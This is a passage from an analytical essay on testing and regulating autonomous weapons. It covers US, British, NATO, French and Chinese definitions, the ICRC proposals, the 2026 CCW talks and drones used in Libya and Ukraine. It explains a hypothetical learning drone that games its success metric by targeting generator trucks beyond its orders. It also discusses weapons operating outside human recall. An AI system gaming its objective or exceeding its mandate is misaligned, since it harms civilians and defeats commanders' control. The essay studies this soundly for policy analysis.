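Ten times as many trials of the same kind would lower the bound only to about 2.0 percent. The testers would do better to find out what that 2 percent might contain. They can't be sure of the figure either, because it is an estimate of how often something they have not thought of will happen.

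An enemy, unlike the weather, will seek out the conditions in which a weapon fails. An opponent who finds a decoy that fools the weapon will deploy as many as possible, so a situation that was rare in testing can become the usual one within weeks. This is a good reason for the directive to emphasise adaptive adversaries. It also means that failure rates measured before a war may understate how often the weapon will fail during it.

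### Partial answers

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. At five minutes each, 60,000 live trials would take 5,000 flying hours, while a thousand computers running in real time could simulate them in five hours. The Department of Defense wants testers to use modelling and simulation whenever feasible to check software after a change. But if the clinic is missing from both the simulated world and the drone's map, the drone will pass all 60,000 trials.

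Testers can also search for failures instead of relying on random trials. If a weapon fails in one out of 10,000 ordinary situations, there is a 74 percent chance that 3,000 random trials will show no failure. An adversarial search starts from a situation that the weapon handles well, changes it slightly, and keeps the changes that bring the weapon closer to a mistake. If a Patriot battery used a learned classifier, testers might find that a steeper descent raises the classifier's estimate that a friendly jet is a missile from 5 to 20 percent. The search would then continue with even steeper descents, perhaps without an IFF reply, until the battery fired.

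Adversarial search works well when near misses can guide it towards failures, but it can find only failures that the simulator can represent. A search that finds nothing does not yield a failure rate, because the 3/n rule requires trials that resemble real missions and the search is designed to select unusual ones. Testers therefore also need random trials to estimate how often a weapon fails, while using adversarial search to learn how it fails.

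Operating limits reduce the number of unforeseen situations the weapon can meet. If the weapon in the calculation above may be used only over open sea, the untested share of its missions might drop from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the bound for all missions would fall to 0.3 percent. Running ten times as many trials improved the bound much less. Horowitz offers a similar rule of thumb, that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well. Enemy ships and aircraft are comparatively easy to recognise. An autonomous tank, which could meet almost anything, is among the hardest systems to build and test. Run-time assurance can enforce some of these limits during a mission, provided the weapon can measure whether it is within them.

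Monitoring weapons in use catches some of the problems that testing misses. The directive requires each service to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. For example, if the radar drone goes from aborting one mission in fifty to one in five, the enemy may have a new decoy. But the people monitoring the weapon learn from missions already flown, and some of those missions may have killed someone.

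The directive does not set an acceptable number of failures. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", the Pentagon's AI chief write guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the director of operational testing set the standards for realistic operational tests. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 requirements as current policy. That June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the rapid update ordered in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) shortened testing.

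The directive sets no numerical threshold for test results. One reason to omit it is that a single threshold would be too strict for a gun that is a ship's last defence against a missile, and too lax for a drone over a city. But without one, an official who approves a weapon can call almost any test result sufficient, and outsiders cannot check that claim unless they know what threshold the official used.

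### Review or prohibition

Human Rights Watch, in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. It welcomed the new geographic limits but objected that officials can waive the senior review. It also objected that nobody has said what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides, and that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure". The directive covers only the Department of Defense, so it excludes the CIA, which has used armed drones.

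The organisation also criticised the new definition of an unintended engagement. In 2012 the term covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, but since 2023 it has covered force "against" them. Read narrowly, the new wording excludes a missile that falls short and hits the clinic, because the drone aimed it at the radar. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the change was meant to broaden the term. The criticism is weakened by the fact that both versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Hitting the clinic would still count if the damage went beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allowed.

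A bigger disagreement concerns the word "control". Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and it noticed that the department had deleted several references to control in 2023. The same official said the deletions were "for technical accuracy", because people had kept asking how control differed from judgment. Horowitz, answering critics in general, objects that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. For example, nobody approves a radar-guided missile's final approach after a crew has fired it.

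The point is fair for missiles but less convincing for weapons that search for hours. A crew firing a guided missile usually knows what it is shooting at, while the commander of the drone in the valley knows only what kind of object the drone will look for. More human control would help in the drone's case if an operator could see the refugees and had a working link.

Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows such weapons to be developed and used, but they fall outside its exemptions for autonomous weapons that use lethal force, so they need a senior review or a waiver. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about the policy. Horowitz, too, thinks it would be much harder to show that a weapon can judge whether a person is a combatant than to show that it can recognise a ship. A farmer carrying a tool, a soldier trying to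 surrender and a medic with a rifle all require different decisions, and testers could add cases like these for years without covering them all.

The calculation with the untested 2 percent therefore supports the critics most strongly where the targets are people, because the untested share is likely to be large and nobody can estimate it well. For a weapon that attacks missiles over open water, the case for review instead of a ban is much stronger. But a review protects people only if the reviewers sometimes reject a weapon, and the Pentagon has not said whether they ever have. Human Rights Watch asked for transparent reviews. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

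## How other states and the treaty talks treat behaviour beyond what was foreseen

The Pentagon expects testers to look for unforeseen behaviour and engineers to correct it. Other governments have dealt with it mostly by defining how far a weapon must go beyond its orders before it counts as fully autonomous, and some promise not to build weapons that go that far. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, now 128, have discussed since 2014 whether autonomous weapons need new rules.

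The radar drone that chose route C did something unforeseen but stayed within its orders. A second invented drone goes beyond its orders, which makes it easier to see what behaviour each government would accept. This drone keeps learning in the field, and its designers count a radar as destroyed once it has been silent for an hour. Enemy crews switch their radars off for a few minutes when they hear the drone, which leaves its missile with no signal to follow. After a dozen flights, the software has learned that every radar has a generator truck beside it and that burning the truck keeps the radar silent for much longer than an hour, so the drone starts targeting generator trucks. This is a clever solution against an air defence unit, but field hospitals also have generator trucks, and the drone could attack those too.

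### Britain's demanding definition

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, on unmanned aircraft, in the same year as the American roadmap. It defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher level intent and direction" and use this understanding, along with what it perceives around it, to bring about a desired state. Such a system can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry expected an autonomous aircraft's overall activity to be predictable, but not necessarily its individual actions.

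Allowing individual actions to be unpredictable leaves room for dangerous ones. The overall activity of the drone on route C is predictable, since it flies out and attacks the radar, but the danger comes from an individual action, its flight over the clinic. However, a machine that understood its commander's intent would probably know that the commander did not want to hit a clinic, so the British definition covers only machines for which much of this problem has already been solved.

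The ministry wrote that autonomous systems would in effect be self-aware, with the same understanding of a situation as a human. A system that followed rules, however complicated, was only automated. By this high standard, the Patriot, the Harpy and both radar drones are automated. The drone that hunts trucks, for example, does not understand why its operators wanted the radar silenced.

In 2017 the ministry replaced the note with Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, which kept the definition. It also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such weapons did not exist and might never exist. The promise therefore restricted nothing that Britain could build at the time, including weapons like the Harpy, which the Pentagon would have called autonomous.

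The definition usefully stops a manufacturer from presenting a good route planner as a machine with judgment, but it made British statements hard to compare with those of other states. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the definition out of step with those of most other governments and asked for a new one by the end of the year. The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition. In its 2022 policy on AI, the ministry relied less on the definition and opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". When another Lords committee asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons in 2023, the government again declined.

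JSP 936, the ministry's directive of November 2024 on dependable AI, avoids much of this argument because it applies to AI throughout the ministry, whether or not anybody calls a system autonomous. It requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their organisations and turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for the people who develop, buy and use the technology. One of these principles, reliability, requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry wants regular reviews of those limits, particularly as systems "learn and evolve over time, or are deployed in new contexts".

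The radar drones went wrong in those two ways: one learned to attack trucks, and the other flew over a place its map did not describe. JSP 936 is therefore more useful than the old definition, since it covers machines that exist. But if a learning drone is reviewed every six months, the review could easily come after the attack on the hospital. People inside the ministry also decide what counts as acceptable.

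### NATO's "optimal but potentially unpredictable" systems

NATO defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters, on the basis of acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness. The definition adds that the system follows an "optimal but potentially unpredictable" course of action. It is less demanding than the British definition because it does not require the system to understand anything.

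Situational awareness means the system's current picture of its surroundings. The drone on route C updates that picture when it detects a new radar, and it recalculates its routes, so it qualifies. "Acquired knowledge" could mean what a system learned in a simulator before the war or over the front yesterday. The drone that hunts trucks therefore qualifies too, provided it stays within its parameters.

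NATO's definition accepts that the course of action may surprise people, so the parameters have to provide most of the protection. If they consist only of a valley and a two-hour limit, hunting trucks is permitted, but a list of target types that omits trucks would rule it out. The word "optimal" adds little, since read literally it would mean that a drone that chose a mediocre route was not autonomous.

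Such a definition does not permit or forbid anything. NATO's rules for using AI are in its October 2021 strategy, in which the allies agreed that AI applications should have well-defined uses and be tested across their whole life cycle. They also wanted people to be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. For the drone that hunts trucks, this works if somebody notices the first burning truck and still has a radio link to the drone. These principles are political commitments, and each country applies them to its own forces.

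### France's bar on changing the mission

France treats weapons that can rewrite their own rules as a separate category. In an opinion of April 2021, the ethics committee of the French armed forces ministry, a panel of civilians and officers, advised France not to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons. The committee defined these as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the framework set for their use, especially the rules for engaging targets, and can decide on actions without any commander assessing the situation.

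France accepted partially autonomous lethal weapons. These may identify, classify and attack targets on their own, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned them these tasks within limits of time, space and conditions. They must not change their mission or rules of engagement without approval from the command. Many of these weapons would count as autonomous weapons under the American directive, so French and American officials may mean quite different systems when they use that term.

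The French approach deals more directly with the two radar drones than any other national approach. The drone on route C may choose any route because it is still attacking the target its commander gave it. The drone that hunts trucks has given itself a new kind of target, which the French approach prohibits unless a commander approves the change.

It is hard to tell when a learning system changes its rules, because a trained policy has no written rule to check. After three flights, a drone might attack a truck in one out of a hundred suitable situations, after eight flights in one out of ten, and after twelve in nine out of ten. Each update would be small, and none would look like a change of mission. Engineers could address this by keeping the list of permitted targets outside the learned part of the software, where the policy cannot alter it. They could also switch off learning during flights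 and have the command approve each new version on the ground. Either solution reduces the adaptability that makes a learning drone attractive.

The French definition also shares a weakness with the British one. It describes the forbidden weapon so narrowly that an armed force would have little reason to acquire one, since few commanders would want a machine that ignores the framework they set. The conditions on partially autonomous weapons therefore matter more in practice than the refusal of fully autonomous ones.

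### China's five characteristics

Of these governments, only China has included learning beyond expectations in its description of the weapons it wants to restrict. Its position paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The right-hand column below applies them to the drone that hunts trucks.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the Chinese paper | The drone that hunts trucks |
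|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill. | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task. | Yes, if nobody supervises it after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started. | No, an operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. | No, it attacks only trucks beside radars, or what it takes for them |
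| Evolution | It learns from its environment and expands its functions in a way "exceeding human expectations". | Yes |

The evolution clause is sensibly limited to learning that expands what the machine can do, so it does not cover every surprise. AlphaGo's move on the fifth line surprised onlookers, but the program was still playing Go, and the dogfighting agents that attacked head-on were still dogfighting. A drone built to attack radars that now attacks trucks has acquired a new function, which is more serious. The clause leaves open whose expectations count. An engineer who has read about specification gaming might have expected the drone to attack trucks, while the commander did not.

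If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall within the category, the drone is excluded because it has only three. A manufacturer could also keep a weapon that learned to attack anything at all out of the category by adding a working recall command. Hardly any armed force would want a weapon with all five, because it would kill without regard to its targets and its owner could not stop it. Such a weapon would also be unlawful already, because the law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The paper introduces the list with the words "include but not be limited to", which would allow further characteristics, but requiring those as well would make the category even narrower.

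During the same session in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. This conceded little because the category was so narrow. In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military uses of AI in general that called for human control over weapon systems. China's working paper of July 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the five characteristics from 2018, and acceptable ones. The acceptable ones may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the law of war.

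These categories leave a wide gap. If enemy jamming cuts the radio link to the drone that hunts trucks, the drone is not "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it still picks out one kind of object and so is not indiscriminate. Many of the weapons that armed forces want because they keep working under jamming fall into this gap, and China has not explained which rules should apply to them.

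### The Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which looks after the Geneva Conventions, focused on how well people can foresee what a weapon will do, rather than on how clever or independent the weapon is. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The user does not choose, or even know, the exact target, time and place.

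The ICRC wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. For all others it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

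A weapon can be accurate and still have unpredictable effects. An old artillery gun might land half its shells within 100 metres of its aim point. The crew can't predict where the next shell will fall, but they know the spread and can judge whether a village is too close. The drone that hunts trucks may hit within two metres of its aim point every time, but its effects are much harder to predict because the commander does not know what it will aim at. The gun might therefore pass the ICRC's test, while the drone would probably fail it despite being far more accurate.

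The ban would cover weapons designed "or used" in an unpredictable way. The same drone could therefore be lawful over open sea, where the only generators are on warships, and prohibited over a town. This makes sense because a weapon's surroundings determine much of what it does, but it also means a laboratory certificate cannot establish that the weapon is lawful.

The weak point in the ICRC's wording is "sufficiently", because testing cannot determine how much predictability is enough. The proposal could exclude almost every learning weapon or almost none, depending on who applies it. But vagueness alone is a poor reason to reject it. Commanders already have to apply a similarly vague standard, since the law of war forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians compared with the military advantage.

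The ICRC also wants people to be able to explain a weapon's effects as well as predict them. A trained classifier might mistake a hospital generator for a military one in 2 percent of cases every year without anyone knowing why. That error rate would be predictable as long as nothing changed, but nobody could tell whether a new model of hospital generator would raise it to 50 percent.

### The case for relying on existing law

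Some governments think the ban is unnecessary. Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties on the conduct of war, prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. A weapon whose targets nobody can predict would already break this rule. Article 36 of the protocol also obliges its members to carry out a weapons review, a legal check of whether a new weapon or a new way of using one would violate international law. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it also reviews its weapons.

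Before the Review Conference of November 2026, the United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding document would be best. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises its reasons. States could revise such a document more easily as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also thought that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Russia also cited one of its earlier papers, in which it wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

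The argument about civilians has some force, but only for autonomous weapons that behave predictably. A drone that recognises buildings and breaks off its attack may do less harm than an artillery battery firing at the same radar. The argument doesn't apply to the drone that hunts trucks, because its owner cannot say in advance whether it will do less harm.

Existing law clearly forbids a weapon that attacks at random and clearly permits one that shoots down missiles over empty sea. A drone that learns falls between these cases, and two honest lawyers could reach opposite conclusions about it because the protocol does not specify how well an attacker must know the weapon's effects. Weapons reviews do little to settle such disagreements, because few states are known to conduct them and those that do rarely publish the results. If the drone starts targeting trucks after twelve flights, it is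 no longer the weapon the lawyers approved, and each state decides for itself whether the change calls for another review.

Most governments at the 2026 conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. France, Germany and five other European countries proposed a compromise in 2022, under which states would outlaw autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. The effect of this two-tier approach depends almost entirely on how strict the regulations for the second tier are.

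### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework treaty to which states add protocols for particular weapons. In 1995, for example, they banned lasers designed to blind people, which no armed force had yet used. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the member states asked this group to draft the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

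The group finished in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on the text. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement because the Netherlands had overseen the talks. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technical components that can kill and that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening.

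The experts left out attacks in which the people who plan and carry them out decide on the specific target and the time. If an officer orders the first radar drone to destroy a particular radar at nine o'clock, the text does not cover the drone, even though it will choose route C and fly over the clinic. The talks concern machines that choose targets. A machine that only optimises how it reaches a target can also kill people nobody meant to harm, but only the general law of war covers such deaths.

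For weapons inside the definition, 日本時事新聞 lists several measures to help states comply with the law. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models and against automation bias in operators. Responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine.

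These limits also constrain a system that learns. A time limit and a boundary around a valley hold whatever the software has learned, as long as the learned policy cannot change them. A limit on target types would stop the attacks on trucks if engineers enforced it separately from the policy. But if the drone's own classifier decided what counted as a radar, the limit could weaken as the classifier became less accurate.

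The experts left the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour out of the final text, although it had wide support, according to the ICRC's working paper for the conference. The ICRC found that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions, and had done little more than confirm general principles of existing law. The measures therefore call for states to keep a weapon within bounds, but do not set a degree of unpredictability at which states must give it up.

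### The Review Conference of November 2026

States review the whole convention roughly every five years. The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying that Russia blocked the opening over the European Union's right to speak. The states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and talked informally all week. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged them in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

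They had several proposals for what the experts should do next.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a non-binding document | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | a new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | a new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
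| Final decision | an instrument of undecided legal nature | report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The plan for a protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week, but the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the negotiations, describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. On Friday the delegates considered a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what the term meant. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

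At about two in the morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold also reports talk in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

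The experts will therefore draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states to implement it, and whether it needs codifying or developing. Then they will recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block it. The first session starts on 1 March 2027.

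Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is defensible on one point, because the experts may now draft the instrument itself, whereas since 2023 they had only been allowed to draft elements of it. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and pointed to signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. The conference did not change the law on such weapons, and at half past three the delegates had dropped the wording that a ban would have needed.

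### Votes in New York and a treaty elsewhere

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a single state cannot block its resolutions. These are not binding, but they show how much support a proposal has. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
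| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | a report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | talks in New York open to all states |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | a move to negotiations on an instrument |

Support has barely changed in four years, although the requests have become more demanding. The opponents have changed more. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against in 2023, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States did so on 29 October 2026. China abstained both times, which fits its habit of supporting restrictions in principle while defining the restricted weapons very narrowly. The figures for 2023 are from a United Nations record, and those for 2024 and 2025 are from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156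 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, both by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

A state can vote for negotiations on an instrument and prefer a voluntary one, so the 163 votes are not a count of states that want a binding treaty. At the Review Conference three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST.

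These states could negotiate without the others. A group of countries led by Norway did so for cluster munitions after talks under the convention stalled, and concluded a treaty in 2008. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what the experts achieve by 2028 and on whether the supporters are willing to act. Løvold sees no point in waiting. Outside the convention, the supporters could write the ban on unpredictable weapons back into the text and would not need Russia's consent to the word "negotiate".

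The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Lithuania left it in 2025. 日本時事新聞 similarly argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A treaty can still influence states that stay out, for instance by making manufacturers and banks wary of a weapon. This influence would probably be weaker for systems that learn in the field than for cluster munitions, because an inspector can recognise a cluster bomb by opening it, but a drone that learns may look exactly like one that does not. A software update can also quickly turn one kind of drone into the other.

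## What weapons used in Libya and Ukraine show

The drone that taught itself to hunt trucks is hypothetical. To show that a real weapon has found its own solution in an unforeseen situation, investigators would need evidence that no operator picked the target and that the designers had not prepared the weapon for that situation. Most of the public evidence concerns only the choice of target, and much of it comes from one side in a war or from a company trying to sell a product.

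### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition, a small drone that carries explosives and can circle before it dives at a target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the UN arms embargo, reported that forces of the Turkish-backed Tripoli government used it in 2020 against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

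Because of the "or", the first statement would be true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack. The second describes how the weapons had been set up, not a strike. The panel gives no date, place or number of casualties for any Kargu-2 attack, and its annex on the drone is only an infographic. For the whole passage on the fighting, it cites confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media commentary. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The panel had less reason than later readers to establish whether they had, since the drone's presence in Libya was enough to breach the embargo.

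The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Tan reports that STM says a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes. Yet according to The Independent, STM has described the Kargu as using machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage targets". A company has a commercial reason to advertise such an ability and a strong reason to deny it after a UN report, so neither statement settles whether the Kargu can strike autonomously.

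Even on the most dramatic reading, in which a Kargu-2 attacked a convoy on its own, the case would be evidence of a machine choosing a target but not of one coping with something nobody foresaw. The weapon would have compared its camera picture with categories learned in training and attacked a match, much as the Harpy does with radar signals. (The panel also lists a Harpy among the arms that reached the Tripoli side in 2020.) And a retreating convoy is the kind of target that designers of such a weapon expect.

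### Guidance for the final approach

Both sides in Ukraine use a more limited kind of autonomy on a large scale. Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming or a hill can cut just before impact. With final-approach guidance, the pilot finds a target and marks it on the video. The software then follows that object from one frame to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the link is lost.

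CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, describes the Molniya, a Russian drone built from foam and plywood that originally cost about $300. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet, which costs around $50,000. The Molniya's basic software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but does not recognise tanks or trucks. If a bus drove between the drone and the truck it was following, the software might follow the bus instead.

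Outsiders can easily misjudge how much of an attack the software flew. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. But when the manufacturer publicised Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video suggested a person was steering. The same caution should apply to footage in which a drone seems to be searching for targets by itself.

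Ukraine used software of this general kind in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the quadcopters could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and use their cameras to identify and prioritise targets. Ranking the aircraft in view is a form of optimisation, but the planners had sent the drones to attack aircraft and had prepared for the loss of the signal.

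Engineers can foresee a lost link and program a response before launch. Suppose a drone has locked on to a parked bomber and loses its link ten seconds before impact. The software continues the attack, as the pilot wanted. If a fire engine with a crew of four pulls up beside the bomber during those ten seconds, the software still steers for the bomber, because nobody has programmed a response to that and the software has no means of detecting it. A pilot with a working link might have turned the drone away, so software that copes well with jamming also makes it more likely that something unforeseen will happen when no human can intervene.

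### What examiners found in the V2U

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms, comes closer to what the Pentagon described in 2011. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who had inspected recovered examples, said Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

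The drone has satellite and inertial guidance, and Ukrainian military intelligence thinks it can also navigate by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the terrain. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of November 2026, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this technique, called scene matching, in the 1980s. It can fail where the ground no longer looks like the stored images, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that heavy fighting can change the terrain that much. A laser sensor pointing downwards may help by measuring height or the shape of the ground.

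Ukrainian intelligence called the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" the drone's key feature, as quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). Examiners found a small Nvidia computer of a type that can run image recognition on board. CSIS reports that the software includes YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that marks objects in a picture and assigns each to a category it has learned. Such a network can detect a vehicle that was not in its training data if it resembles those that were, but this does not establish whether the vehicle is carrying ammunition or parcels.

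The drones also fly in groups of up to about seven with coloured markings on their wings. CSIS thinks they may recognise each other by these colours without radio, which would leave an enemy no radio link between them to jam, but it acknowledges that this is an inference. When air defences destroy one drone, the others reportedly scatter and regroup.

A strike in May 2025 comes closer than any other incident to a machine finding its own solution. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. They had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS adds that they left a preplanned mission to do so. If that is right, the drones changed their plan as a group because of something they detected.

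There are good reasons to doubt this. The early V2Us carried a modem for the mobile phone network, and Long War Journal writes that an operator could use it to fly them by hand. Examiners were still finding modems in drones recovered in June and July 2025, and the versions without one date from October and November. An operator could therefore probably still have intervened when the drones attacked the village. The plan is also hard to establish. If the drones had orders to search an area and attack any vehicles they found, they did not leave their mission.

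John Hardie of Long War Journal offers two explanations if the drones did choose the targets. The software may be unable to tell certain civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers on both sides often drive them. A strike would leave the same damage whether the software had misidentified the target or worked as its developers intended.

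### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

In CSIS's April report, Kateryna Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U. Tan also writes that the drone can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. But *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper that Bondar co-wrote, says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the weapon itself, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. A few pages later, the same paper says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

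Much of this contradiction arises because "autonomous" has two meanings. The July paper describes a system that receives a goal and works out how to achieve it, which is close to the Pentagon's 2011 definition. The table applies its list of abilities to the V2U.

| Ability | What analysts report about the V2U |
|---|---|
| Plans its own route | Largely no: it starts with a preplanned mission, though it may take evasive action |
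| Navigates without GPS | Yes, with a camera and a laser sensor |
| Finds and identifies a target | Yes, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Chooses how to strike | Unclear: groups have circled before diving, but nobody has shown what decided this |

Under US policy, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets once activated, so the third row would be enough to qualify the V2U. It could still fall well short of the July paper's test.

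The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that drones with machine learning can perform tasks they have been trained for, but cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning. The V2U's history is stronger evidence for this view than the single incident in Velykyi Burluk is against it. Russian developers started training the drones to dodge after Ukraine began hunting them with small interceptors, and someone removed the modem when jamming threatened the link. The V2U has changed quickly during the war, but as far as anyone has shown, people made most of the changes between flights.

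### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The best physical evidence so far comes from an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian experts and officials who had examined the wreckage. The drones were Molniyas, but they had much more than the basic software that follows a marked object. They carried cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the experts could see images of the terrain and read the code, which showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. According to dev.ua, these included propane tanks.

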